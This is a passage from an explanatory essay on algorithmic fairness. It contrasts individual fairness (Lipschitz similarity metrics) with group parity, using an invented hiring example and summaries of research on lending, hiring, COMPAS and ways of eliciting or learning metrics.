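### No gap deduction, unequal rates

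Now suppose that the employer drops the gap deduction instead of holding a lottery, and keeps the threshold at 60. Three more people from A pass and eight more from B, for totals of 53 and 38. Dana passes with 64 points and Erin fails with 46. Decisions no longer depend on gaps, and people with the same experience and test result always get the same decision. But the ratio is 38/53, or 0.72.

In the earlier example of conditional parity, 72 of the 120 applicants without a gap passed, as did 8 of the 80 with one. All 11 new passes go to people with gaps, which brings them to 19 of 80, or 24%, compared with 60% for everyone else. The remaining shortfall must come from weaker experience and test results among applicants with gaps, perhaps because they gained less experience while out of work.

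If the employer replaced the strict cut-off with a chance of selection that rises gradually with the score, its decisions would come closer to satisfying the Lipschitz condition, but this change alone would not close the gap between the groups.

### When fairness to individuals brings parity

Dwork and colleagues proved a theorem about when the Lipschitz condition leads to demographic parity. It uses the earthmover distance, which measures how far apart two groups are as a whole. Imagine each group as a pile of earth spread over the possible combinations of features. The earthmover distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels:

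EM(A, B) = the minimum of Σ h(x, y) × dist(x, y)

Here h(x, y) is the share of the earth that we move from x to y, and the minimum is over all ways of turning A's pile into B's. For every classifier that satisfies the Lipschitz condition with total variation distance,

|P(d = 1 | G = A) − P(d = 1 | G = B)| ≤ EM(A, B)

If the metric never puts two people more than 1 apart, some Lipschitz classifier also reaches this limit exactly.

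When the groups are the same size, pairing each member of A with a different member of B shows why the inequality holds. Within a pair, the two people's chances of passing differ by no more than the distance between them, so the groups' average chances differ by no more than the average distance across pairs. This is true of any such pairing, including the one with the smallest average distance.

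Suppose a metric looks only at gaps and puts people with a gap at distance δ from people without one. Gaps appear on 60% of B's CVs and 20% of A's, so matching the groups means moving 40% of B a distance δ, and the earthmover distance is 0.4δ. With δ = 1, the limit on a Lipschitz classifier's parity difference is 0.40. Accepting everyone without a gap and nobody with one reaches that limit, since 80% of A and 40% of B pass. With δ = 0.25, the parity difference cannot exceed 0.10. With δ = 0, the metric treats all applicants in both groups as identical, so everyone must get the same chance.

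*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) summarizes the theorem by saying that individual fairness implies group fairness if and only if the distance between the groups is small. The "only if" means that when the groups are far apart, some Lipschitz classifiers violate parity badly, not that all of them do. A classifier that gives everyone the same chance of a positive decision always satisfies both individual fairness and parity.

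The theorem also implies a minimum distance between the groups. After the employer drops the gap deduction, acceptance rates differ by 0.15, so any metric under which the new rule is individually fair must put the groups at least 0.15 apart.

### Groups that are far apart

Dwork and colleagues use an example about loan advertisements to show why large differences between groups cause a conflict between group and individual fairness. In round numbers, suppose 100 of 1,000 people belong to a minority. A metric related to credit scores divides everyone into two clusters. The low cluster contains 90 people from the minority and 90 from the majority, and the high cluster contains the other 10 from the minority and 810 from the majority. Under the metric, people in the same cluster are practically identical and people in different clusters are very far apart. A lender wants to offer better terms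 to the high cluster.

If the lender shows the better offer to everyone in the high cluster and no one in the low one, 10% of the minority and 90% of the majority see it. This satisfies the Lipschitz condition, which barely restricts how differently the lender may treat people who are far apart. Parity requires both groups to have the same average chance of seeing the better offer. If p is the chance in the low cluster and q the chance in the high one, the minority's average is 0.9p + 0.1q and the majority's is 0.1p + 0.9q. These are equal only if p = q, so to satisfy parity as well, the lender must ignore the clusters and give everyone the same chance.

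Without a parity requirement, a lender that wants to avoid the minority could show the low cluster a hostile message instead of an offer. This would drive away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority while still treating similar people alike. The Lipschitz condition can therefore permit deliberate discrimination if the metric puts most of a minority far from most of the majority.

For such cases, Dwork and colleagues suggest keeping parity and enforcing the Lipschitz condition within each group but not between them. Their procedure matches each minority member with a weighted mix of majority members. The matches must cover the majority evenly and be as close as possible under the metric. It then finds the best Lipschitz rule for the majority and gives each minority member the average treatment of their matches. A simpler rule that required parity but ignored distances between the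 groups would let a decision-maker deliberately pick the minority's weakest candidates.

A rough version for the hypothetical employer would match applicants by rank, so the best 50 in B pass along with the best 50 in A. If Dana is 31st in B, she passes and no longer depends on luck, but an applicant from A with the same record still fails.

Loosening the Lipschitz condition so that treatment may differ by up to K times the distance doesn't avoid that last comparison. If the metric ignores group, Dana and the applicant from A are at distance 0, so the allowed difference is 0 for any K. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) shows more generally that, under two assumptions, the predictor with the smallest squared error among those that satisfy parity violates the Lipschitz condition for every K. One of the assumptions is that the original predictions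 don't already satisfy parity.

### Seeking parity without the group label

An employer that matches by rank within each group must use the group label when it makes decisions, which it may want to avoid for legal reasons. Some methods use the label only during training, when they adjust the classifier until the groups' acceptance rates are close. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) shows that such methods can harm members of the group they are meant to help.

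Suppose, for example, that the invented employer has 80 places and, as in the split above, people with the same gap status pass at the same rate in both groups. Let g be the pass rate of people with a gap and n the pass rate of people without one. A's overall rate is 0.2g + 0.8n and B's is 0.6g + 0.4n, so parity requires g = n. With 80 places for 200 people, both must be 40%. To equalize the rates, the employer would have to replace the deduction for a gap with a bonus.

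| Passes | A, no gap (80 people) | A, gap (20) | B, no gap (40) | B, gap (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the deduction | 48 | 2 | 24 | 6 |
| With a bonus that gives parity | 32 | 8 | 16 | 24 |

Each group now has 40 passes, but members of B without a gap have eight fewer than before, and members of A with a gap have six more. The rule helps people who look like typical members of B, whether or not they are in B.

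Lipton and colleagues produced the same effect with simulated hiring data. Past hiring depended only on experience, and women averaged about 5 years of it while men averaged 11. Women also tended to have longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. An ordinary classifier trained on these records had a disparate impact ratio of 0.26. A constrained classifier that didn't use sex as an input raised the ratio to 1.05 by favoring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted some long-haired men with much less.

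Nobody would knowingly give a hiring algorithm data on hair length, so the researchers also used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's program at a large US university. Men and women had been admitted at almost equal rates. To simulate past bias, the researchers changed a quarter of the women's positive labels to negative ones. In the half of the data kept for testing, the constraint turned 43 acceptances into rejections, and five of those 43 people were women whose other features resembled those of male applicants. This is a small number among more than 4,000 people, and the bias was artificial. The result shows that the problem can occur outside a toy example, but gives little evidence of how common it is.

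The alternative is to use the group label openly and set a separate threshold for each group. Lipton and colleagues prove that this gives the highest accuracy for any required level of parity. It also preserves the order of applicants within each group, and the decision-maker can choose thresholds that leave the disadvantaged group no worse off. In the admissions data, the constrained classifier could not exceed a ratio of 0.78, while separate thresholds reached about 1 with less than a 1% further loss of accuracy. However, people with identical records can get different decisions because of their group.

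Hiding the label could also affect what people do later. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that such a method would favor applicants from subfields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants from machine learning. This would disadvantage women in machine learning and give future students an incentive to follow the existing split.

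### Splitting one measure into two parts

Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, put group and individual unfairness on a single scale. They borrow an index that economists use for income inequality and apply it to the benefit each person gets from a decision. The benefit is

b = d − Y + 1

It is 2 for someone who passes without deserving to, 1 for someone who gets the decision they deserve, and 0 for someone who deserves to pass but fails. With n people and a mean benefit of μ, the index is

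I = (1/2n) × Σ [(b/μ)² − 1]

This index equals the variance of the benefits divided by twice the squared mean, so it is 0 when everyone benefits equally. It is the sum of a between-group part and a within-group part. The between-group part is the index recalculated after replacing each person's benefit with their group's average. The within-group part is the remainder, which is a weighted sum of the inequality inside each group.

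The example of the invented employer supposed that 50 people in each group would do the job well, including 40 of the 50 who passed in A and 24 of the 30 who passed in B. In A, 10 people have a benefit of 2, 80 have 1 and 10 have 0, for an average of 1. In B, 6 people have a benefit of 2, 68 have 1 and 26 have 0, for an average of 0.80. The index is 0.154, of which only 0.006 comes from the difference between the groups' averages.

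If the employer now passes 20 more people from B, the average benefit in B rises to 1 whichever 20 it picks, so the between-group part is 0.

| Who the 20 are | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the original rule) | 0.006 | 0.148 | 0.154 |
| People who would do the job well | 0 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| A random draw, on average | 0 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| People who would do it badly | 0 | 0.180 | 0.180 |

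An employer that looked only at the between-group part would have no reason to prefer the second row to the last. Speicher and colleagues prove a general version of this for two classifiers under the same accuracy requirement, where the first minimizes total unfairness and the second minimizes only the between-group part. If their between-group parts differ, the second classifier has more unfairness within groups and more in total.

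The same pattern appeared in the COMPAS data on reoffending. As a constraint on the difference in false negative rates between white and other defendants tightened, unfairness among white defendants rose almost continuously. Total unfairness also rose over part of the range. In another test on these data, the between-group part of total unfairness never exceeded about 0.01, while the total reached nearly 0.6.

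Group disparities can matter even when the between-group part is a small share of the total. A few group averages vary less than thousands of individual results, and splitting the groups further never reduces the between-group part. In the hiring example, the between-group part is 4% of the total, but the disparate impact ratio is 0.60, which would draw a regulator's attention.

The index also only partly addresses Dana's complaint. It doesn't depend on who gets which benefit, so swapping the results of two equally deserving people leaves it unchanged. Like equalized odds, it also requires knowing who deserved to pass.

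### Recent evidence from lending and hiring

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested the effect of adding a parity constraint to a trained classifier. The study applied a Fairlearn tool that sets thresholds separately for each group to 21 combinations of a model and a domain. The eight domains included criminal justice, lending, health care and education, though two of them used the same data. The constraint reduced the parity difference in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 0.2, and increased it in 3 of the 4 where it had been below 0.05.

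Some of the failures came from tiny groups. The measure compares the highest group rate with the lowest, and the COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, 13 of the 14 high-disparity cases improved.

The lending results are more worrying, because the ratios looked excellent. In data from Lending Club, an online lender, one model predicted default 2.78 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest, although the actual default rates differed by a factor of only 1.44. The constraint brought the ratio to 0.97, but it also raised the share of borrowers predicted to default from under 4% to about 40% in all four groups, when the actual rate was 20%. If a lender turned down everyone predicted to default, poor borrowers would be far worse off than before the correction.

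The same thing happened on a smaller scale with a set of loans to farm businesses. The ratio between partnerships and corporations rose from 0.65 to 1.04 as predicted default rates rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%. The actual default rate was 5%.

The parity constraint may not be the main cause of these increases. The tool chose thresholds to maximize balanced accuracy, which gives defaulters and non-defaulters equal weight, while the original models used the standard threshold. Narla did not test balanced accuracy without the constraint. The study also didn't measure individual fairness directly, but its results are a good reason to ask for the rates behind any ratio.

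*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on real applicants rather than a benchmark. Pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games, provided records of 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. A model scored each application and either recommended the applicant or didn't.

Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But in about 10.6% of the positions tested, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications. A group measure can therefore be satisfactory overall but poor for some positions.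 The true extent of these disparities is uncertain because about 60% of applicants did not report their race.

The researchers then tracked individuals across applications. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and of those who applied to ten, 4% got none. Both figures are higher than they would be if decisions for different positions were independent.

Acceptance rates don't show whether different employers reject the same people. Suppose two employers consider the same 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and each accepts 50 from each group. If their decisions are independent, about 25 people in each group are rejected by both. If they use the same model, 50 are. The ratio between the groups' acceptance rates is 1 at both employers in either case. The Lipschitz condition doesn't show the difference either, since two employers can each treat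 similar people alike and still reject the same ones.

It's less clear that the people without any recommendation were treated unfairly. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, and weak applicants would fail repeatedly under any sensible system. For comparison, they used an earlier experiment with 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms, where rejections were roughly independent. But that experiment used résumés designed to be similarly appealing, which removes one of the main reasons for repeated rejection.

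A simulation gives some evidence that these applicants were not simply unemployable. The researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. When the simulated applicants applied only to positions connected to their actual choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

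### Is the conflict only apparent?

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) argues that group and individual measures don't rest on conflicting principles. They seem to conflict because people combine a group measure based on one assumption about the world with an individual measure based on the opposite assumption.

Choosing a group measure or a similarity metric involves an assumption about why the groups differ. If the differences come from choices for which people are responsible, then two people with the same record are similar whatever their group. A suitable group measure is then equal calibration, which requires predicted probabilities to match actual outcomes equally well in each group and allows acceptance rates to differ. If the differences come from unjust social structures, demographic parity is more suitable, and so is a similarity metric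 that adjusts for group. In Binns's example, a college concludes that adversity lowers one group's SAT scores by 100 points on average. It would then treat an applicant from that group who scored 1,500 as similar to an applicant from the other group who scored 1,600.

On this view, someone who objects that parity favors less qualified people is really objecting to the assumption about unjust structures. The earthmover theorem supports part of this argument. Allowing for group membership in the metric can bring the groups closer together, and if they are close enough, every Lipschitz classifier nearly satisfies parity.

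Binns also rejects the idea that only individual measures treat people as individuals. A classifier gives the same result to everyone with the same features, so it still judges people by a generalization. To consider Dana's case entirely on its merits, the employer would have to look at facts beyond the classifier's three features, such as why she has a gap.

The argument applies well to the employer that drops the gap deduction and ends up with a ratio of 0.72. If the remaining differences in experience result from choice, the employer can defend both the ratio and each decision. If they exist because members of B were unfairly kept out of work, both are open to criticism. Suppose Erin lost three years of experience this way. Crediting her with those years would add 15 points to her 46, and she would pass with 61.

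Real cases will often lie between these extremes, as Binns recognizes. Crediting lost experience might raise B's passes from 38 to 45, with personal choices explaining the rest of the shortfall. A metric can include this partial allowance, whereas parity requires the whole difference to disappear. An allowance based on group is also only an average. By Zatz's reasoning, 40 of the 60 people in B with gaps have them because of their group membership, so crediting all 60 would include 20 who would have had a gap anyway.

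The lottery is a harder case for Binns. If no allowance is made for group, Dana should have the same chance as an applicant from A with her record, but her chance is 0.29 and that applicant's is 0. If an allowance cancels the effect of her gap, she should have the same chance as Frank, whose chance is 1. The lottery is therefore unfair to individuals under either assumption, even though it satisfies parity.

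This doesn't refute the claim that the principles are compatible, since the employer could have reached parity by choosing its 20 people more carefully. But Binns also writes that a college that blames unjust structures could equally choose a group measure or an individual one. The choice matters a lot for Dana, because only an individual measure would rule out the lottery.

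## Choosing who counts as similar

An individual measure can rule out the lottery only after someone has decided how similar Dana is to the other applicants. An auditor must decide which features count, how much weight each gets, how much difference in treatment to tolerate, and whether to compare scores or final decisions. Any of these choices can change the finding about Dana.

### Features and weights

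An auditor can loosen the Lipschitz condition by multiplying the distance between two people by a constant, here called L, which sets the tolerance:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ L × dist(x, y)

With L = 1, this is the original condition. For any pair, the smallest L that avoids a violation is D divided by dist.

If only experience and test results count, Dana and Frank are at distance 0 but get opposite decisions, so the classifier violates individual fairness for every constant L. If the gap counts as a distance of 1, there is no violation at L = 1.

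The table adds two metrics between these extremes. It also gives the result for an auditor who compares the two scores, 56 and 64, and counts a 100-point gap as a difference of 1.

| What the metric counts | Distance between Dana and Frank | Smallest L, comparing decisions | Smallest L, comparing scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience and test result only | 0 | none is enough | none is enough |
| The gap as well, at 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 |
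| The gap as well, at 0.25 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.32 |
| All three features, with the employer's own weights | 0.08 | 12.5 | 1 |

Doubling the tolerance L has the same effect as doubling every distance, so a large L can make up for a strict metric. But no L can increase a distance of zero, so whether a difference between two people counts at all matters more than its exact weight.

In the last row, an employer will always pass the test if the auditor copies the employer's weights into the metric, because no two applicants' scores can then differ by more than the distance between them. An employer that deducted 30 points for a gap would pass just as easily as one that deducted 8. The auditor therefore has to take the metric from a source other than the classifier.

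*Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) proposes an experiment for deciding whether the similarity metric for tools that predict reoffending should include a disputed feature such as race. Crowdworkers judge whether it is fair that two defendants received very different risk scores when one version of the metric rates them as highly similar. Each worker sees only the features that this version uses. The researchers then calculate from the answers how badly each version fits people's sense of fairness. They would leave race out if the version with race fit significantly worse than a version without any disputed features. An auditor could run the same experiment on employment gaps, but it would show only whether people think gaps should matter.

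### How much difference is acceptable

Two people can agree that Dana and Frank are similar and still disagree about whether an 8-point difference between them is too much. *Elicited Adaptation* (2026) therefore treats similarity and tolerance as separate questions, using the COMPAS data on reoffending. In the similarity study, ten annotators judged whether a risk assessment should treat the two defendants in a pair similarly, for 500 pairs per community.

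The tolerance study used only pairs that a community's standard already counted as similar. Thirty Black and thirty white respondents each looked at 200 such pairs from the corresponding community, with both risk scores, and said whether the difference in scores was acceptable. The 12,000 answers cover five ranges of score difference. An auditor could use data like these to look for the point at which most people stop accepting a difference, and to check whether that point is the same for both groups of respondents.

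### Scores, decisions and cut-offs

A score can satisfy individual fairness while the decisions based on it do not, as Räz (2023) notes in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*. In the last row of the table, for example, the scores pass at L = 1, but the decisions pass only if L is at least 12.5. Comparing only decisions, however, can miss differences in how people are scored. Dana and Erin both fail, so D is 0 even though Erin lost 8 points for her gap. With four more years of experience, Erin would score 58 with the deduction and 66 without it, and the deduction would keep her from getting the place.

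Dana is complaining about a rejection, so it is natural to compare decisions in her case. But a fixed cut-off then gives opposite decisions to people who barely differ, like the earlier applicants with 59 and 60 points, and finer scores make the violation worse. Suppose one test point counts as a distance of 0.1, and the test reports results to two decimal places. Two applicants each have 8 years of experience and no gap. One gets 6.66 on the test, scores 59.98 and fails, while the other gets 6.67, scores 60.01 and passes. The distance between them is 0.001, so L would have to be at least 1,000. More decimal places would require a larger L, and if the test result can take any value, no L is large enough.

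So every employer with a fixed cut-off violates the condition somewhere, and a violation right beside the cut-off is weak evidence of unfairness. Some sharp limits are also useful. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, cites Johnson and Jordan's objection that a strict rule of treating like cases alike would forbid a minimum driving age. Dana and Frank's case is different if the distance between them is 0.

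Applicants may also respond to the cut-off. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, model people who can work to raise their score, and who do so only if a pass is worth the effort. Suppose the invented employer's applicants are willing to work for up to 4 extra points. Everyone who starts at 56 or above then passes, including Dana, while someone who starts at 55.9 makes no effort and fails. The jump from failing to passing has moved from 60 to 56. Effort now jumps at 56 too, from none to the full 4 points that Dana works for.

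Zuo and Khalili prove that a fixed threshold violates individual fairness for every constant, in both outcomes and costs. Their proof assumes that any difference in features produces at least a proportional difference in the score. The employer's score doesn't meet this assumption, because three more years of experience exactly offset five fewer test points. The jump at the threshold still exists, though, for applicants who differ in only one feature.

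Their solution is to draw the threshold at random, with a limit on how likely any narrow range of thresholds can be:

p(t) ≤ M / C

Here p(t) is the probability density at threshold t, M is the largest permitted ratio of a difference in expected outcome to a difference in features, and C is the fastest rate at which the score changes with the features. A similar limit applies to differences in cost. Many distributions stay within the limit, so the method divides the range of thresholds into small bins and uses linear programming to find the most accurate distribution.

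If the invented employer picks its threshold uniformly at random between 40 and 80 and applicants don't adapt, Dana and Frank have the same chances as under the earlier random rule, 0.40 and 0.60. Dana can never pass when Frank fails if the employer draws one threshold for everybody, but this happens 16% of the time if it draws separately for each applicant, as the paper's procedure does. The guarantee is the same either way because it concerns only each person's chance, but Frank would have good reason to prefer the single draw.

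The loss in accuracy varied a lot between data sets. In data on 5,000 borrowers, simulated from the distribution of FICO credit scores, the largest ratio of a difference in expected outcome to a difference in features fell from 4.42 with the best fixed threshold to 0.10 with the strictest random one. The F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. In 18,692 records of law students, where the classifier predicted who would pass the bar exam, F1 fell from 0.680 to 0.587 under the loosest limit and to 0.545 under the strictest. The random thresholds had no consistent effect on demographic parity. The parity difference barely changed in the credit data, but in the law school data it rose from 0.443 to 0.476 under the loosest limit and fell to 0.350 under the strictest.

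### Metrics written by experts

The most direct way to get a metric is to ask experts to write one. Dwork and colleagues imagined a metric that reflects the best approximation society can agree on and stays open to revision. An expert on the invented employer's jobs would have to say how many test points a year of experience is worth, and whether an employment gap spent raising children should count the same as one spent in prison. The auditor could then check any pair of applicants, including future ones, against a published standard.

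Few people can define a good measure of similarity. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2019) uses academic hiring as an example, as Kearns and colleagues did. An experienced recruiter may recognize that two candidates from fields with different publication habits are equally strong without being able to write a formula for that judgment.

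Dwork and colleagues also suggested borrowing existing metrics, such as one from a system for diagnosing heart patients. Fleisher replies that a metric developed for another purpose is unlikely to include the moral judgements that fairness requires. Two patients may be alike in every way that matters for a diagnosis, but this doesn't settle which differences between them could fairly count against one of them.

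### Metrics learned from answers

It's easier to ask people about particular cases and let an algorithm work out the rest. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, showed 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of COMPAS records each and asked whether the two people in a pair should get the same prediction. The students saw the defendants' features but not whether the defendants had reoffended, and they received no guidance about what fairness means.

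Each student's answers then became constraints on a classifier. The algorithm looked for the rule that made the fewest errors on the whole data set while treating alike the pairs the student had marked as equal. Other pairs imposed no constraint. The employer's rule would therefore have to treat Dana and Frank alike if the student marked them as equal, but could otherwise treat them as differently as the employer liked. The answers don't produce a distance, so a student can't use them to express the view that Frank should have a slightly better chance.

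In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) tried to recover a metric from people's judgements about COMPAS cases. They had to assume that each person already held a metric and that their judgements expressed it.

Comparisons of three people contain more information than yes-or-no answers about pairs. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, use questions of the form "is person i more similar to person j or to person k?". They assume that the true metric is a Mahalanobis distance, which in its simplest form is a weighted sum of squared differences:

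dist(x, y)² = a × (difference in experience)² + b × (difference in test result)² + c × (difference in gap status)²

The full version also allows interactions between features. Dana differs from Frank only in the gap, so their squared distance is c. She differs from Erin by three years and one test point, so the squared distance between Dana and Erin is 9a + b. If someone says that Dana is more similar to Frank than to Erin, we learn that c is smaller than 9a + b. Many such answers narrow down the weights. People don't always answer consistently, so the method treats answers as random, and they are hardest to predict when the two distances are nearly equal.

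Olson and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges quickly to the true metric. In their experiments, a classifier that was fair under the estimated metric was about as fair under the true one. Both results assume that people's answers come from a true metric of this form. If people care about gaps only when an applicant has little experience, the simple version of the formula won't capture that condition.

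### An arbiter and a few reference people

*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) makes no assumption about the metric's formula. Ilvento's method relies on an arbiter, a fair-minded person who knows the task well and can recognize similarity without having to explain it. The arbiter answers two types of question. Triplet questions, about which of two people is closer to a third, are fairly easy. Distance questions require a number and are hard to answer consistently, so the method uses as few of them as possible.

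The method starts with a reference person, r, and estimates the distance between any two others from their distances to r:

estimated dist(x, y) = |dist(r, x) − dist(r, y)|

By the triangle inequality, the difference between two people's distances from a reference person is never more than the true distance between them. If Frank is the reference person, and the arbiter puts Dana at 0.1 from him and Erin at 0.5, then Dana and Erin must be at least 0.4 apart.

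To estimate everyone's distance from Frank, the algorithm first uses triplet questions to sort people by how close they are to him. It then uses distance questions to find how far the nearest and farthest people are from him. If these distances differ by more than a chosen error, α, it splits the list in half and repeats this step on each half. Otherwise it gives everyone in the range the same distance. Sorting 200 applicants takes roughly 1,500 triplet questions, while asking about every pair would take 19,900 questions. The number of distance questions grows only with 1/α or the logarithm of the number of applicants, whichever is larger.

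One reference person is rarely enough. If Dana and another applicant are both 0.1 from Frank, their estimated distance from each other is 0, though they could be up to 0.2 apart. Ilvento therefore uses several reference people and takes the largest estimate for each pair. Choosing reference people at random works if enough applicants have many close neighbours, but it can take a lot of them. In one of the paper's illustrations, 31% of people each have at least 4% of the population within a distance of 0.1, and the formula gives 156 reference people for a 95% chance of success. Ilvento describes the guarantees as conservative and suggests that choosing reference people more cleverly would reduce the number needed.

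A designer can safely use these estimates, because underestimating distances makes the classifier fairer than necessary. But an auditor who underestimates them may report a violation that doesn't exist, such as a small difference in treatment between Dana and the other applicant at 0.1 from Frank. Before reporting a violation, the auditor should ask the arbiter directly about that pair.

The paper is theoretical, and its main results assume a single arbiter, or several who always agree, whose answers are consistent and don't change over time. A relaxed version accepts approximate numbers and lets the arbiter say that a comparison is too close to decide, but its errors are larger. To extend the metric to new applicants, Ilvento also assumes that an algorithm can learn to tell from someone's features whether they are within a given distance of each reference person.

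### A fairness graph

Lahoti and colleagues replace numerical distances with a fairness graph, in which a link between two people means that they are equally deserving and should get similar treatment. The links can come from direct judgments about pairs of people or from ratings that sort people into classes. If people from different groups are too hard to compare, judges can rank each group separately, and the method links people who fall in the same part of their own group's ranking.

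Dana's case can depend on how finely the method divides the rankings. In the earlier example, she was 31st of 100 in B and Frank was 45th of 100 in A. If the method divides each ranking into quarters, both are in the second quarter and the graph links them. If it uses tenths, Dana is in the fourth and Frank is in the fifth, so the graph doesn't link them. Linking people by rank also assumes that the groups are equally deserving overall, regardless of the recorded outcomes.

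The method then replaces each person's features with a new set of numbers, z, and any ordinary classifier can use these as its inputs. It chooses them to minimize

(1 − γ) × Σ N(i, j) × |z_i − z_j|² + γ × Σ F(i, j) × |z_i − z_j|²

The first sum keeps people close together if they were near neighbours in the original data, since N is positive only for such pairs. The second sum pulls linked people together, since F is 1 for linked pairs and 0 for all others. γ controls the balance between the two sums. The method needs links only for a sample of the training data, and it can process new applicants using their ordinary features.

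The method doesn't guarantee equal treatment of any particular pair, because it penalizes distance between linked people but doesn't forbid it. The researchers measured success by consistency, an average over all linked pairs, so a classifier could have high consistency and still treat Dana and Frank differently.

The best test with real human judgements used data on about 2,000 US communities to predict which were violent. Lahoti and colleagues collected residents' safety ratings, from one to five stars, for about 1,500 of them and built a graph linking communities with similar ratings. Of the methods they compared, only theirs made the classifier more consistent with the graph. It also brought the rates of positive predictions for mostly white and other communities close together. But predictions became less accurate, and less consistent for communities that were near neighbours in the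 original data. Even with only 10% of the ratings, consistency was 59%, compared with 68% with all of them.

Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may favour Black neighbourhoods, because residents tend to see their own area as safe. They also tested the method on COMPAS, where it did about as well as other methods on accuracy and individual fairness and better on group fairness. That test gives no evidence about human judgements, because its links came from the software's own risk scores, ranked separately for Black defendants and others. The researchers chose this approach because they thought no human judge could compare the two groups without repeating historical bias.

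### Can the condition define fairness?

All these methods assume that a good metric would make the Lipschitz condition a good test of fairness. Fleisher argues that the condition could never be a complete test. A college that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, but a capable student could still complain of unfair treatment. Defendants could make the same complaint if a court's software raised everyone's risk score by the same amount for no reason.

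Fleisher is unconvinced by the reply that these cases are unjust or harmful but not unfair, partly because a rejected student who called the treatment unfair would seem to be using the word correctly. Räz adds that rejecting everyone need not be discrimination, since nobody is worse off than others because of their group. So if the employer had rejected Frank too, Dana might still have been treated badly, but she could no longer point to him as evidence.

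Fleisher's more serious objection is that the metric contains the moral judgement that the condition was supposed to provide. He compares two universities that both use race to select students who are likely to succeed. One learns from past decisions to prefer white applicants, and the preference predicts success because Black students face racism at the university and in the job market. The other adds points to Black applicants' SAT scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Each university treats similar people similarly under some metric. We can't say that the second is fairer without a view about which uses of race are fair, and the Lipschitz condition doesn't supply one.

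A defender can accept this and still find the condition useful. Once people have made their moral judgements, they can combine those judgements in a metric and use the condition to find decisions that conflict with them. Fleisher thinks this reply is promising, though it gives up the claim that individual fairness defines fairness. Using the condition this way is also enough for an audit. If the employer agrees in advance that gaps shouldn't count, Dana's case shows that the classifier doesn't follow the employer's own standard.

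Learning the metric from people doesn't remove the problem, because their judgements may be biased. Averaging many answers cancels random errors, but if most judges undervalue applicants from B, the average will be biased too. Fleisher recommends checking the results with group measures, which can reveal bias that appears only across many decisions.

He also doubts that a similarity metric always exists. Suppose an admissions committee can't choose between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then retakes the SAT and gains 20 points. She is now a stronger candidate, but the committee still can't choose. If this meant that the two were equally far from an ideal student, Bridget's distance would have to equal Claire's both before and after the retake. That is impossible, because the retake moved Claire closer to the ideal.

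Ilvento's relaxed arbiter, who may call a comparison too close to decide, offers a partial answer. Suppose the committee can't tell distances apart if they differ by less than 0.05. Bridget could be 0.46 from the ideal, and Claire 0.50 before the retake and 0.42 after it. These distances fit all of the committee's judgements. But another improvement of the same size would put Claire at 0.34, and the committee should then prefer her to Bridget. If it still couldn't choose, the distances would no longer fit its judgements. Fleisher suggests replacing the metric with a partial ranking in such cases, though a ranking doesn't show how large the differences are.

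### Metrics that permit anything

Räz shows that the condition may require very little. Suppose the features identify each person uniquely, for example by including a fingerprint or a photograph, and the metric puts any two people with different features at distance 1. D can't exceed 1, so every classifier satisfies the condition at L = 1. An employer with enough details about each applicant can exploit this even without fingerprints, because it can always find some difference between Dana and Frank and give it a large weight in the metric.

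Even with a sensible metric, the employer can manipulate scores, because the condition limits how far apart people's scores are but not who ranks higher. Suppose the employer's scores satisfy the condition, and the employer then "folds" them between 56 and 64. Scores up to 56 stay the same, scores between 56 and 64 change to 112 minus the score, and higher scores fall by 16. Dana keeps her 56 points, while Frank drops from 64 to 48. No two applicants are further apart than before, so the new scores also satisfy the condition, but Dana now ranks above Frank. If one group has many members in the folded range, the manipulation hurts that group most.

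A defender could say that this freedom is intentional, since the condition forces people to state their choice of metric openly. Räz agrees that openness has value but sees no reason why a metric should be the only way to express such choices. He recommends combining individual measures with group measures and, where they fit the task, adding other requirements such as preserving the order of applicants. An auditor can also fix the features and the metric before looking at any decisions, so that nobody can choose them to excuse a particular result.

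### Comparing base rates instead

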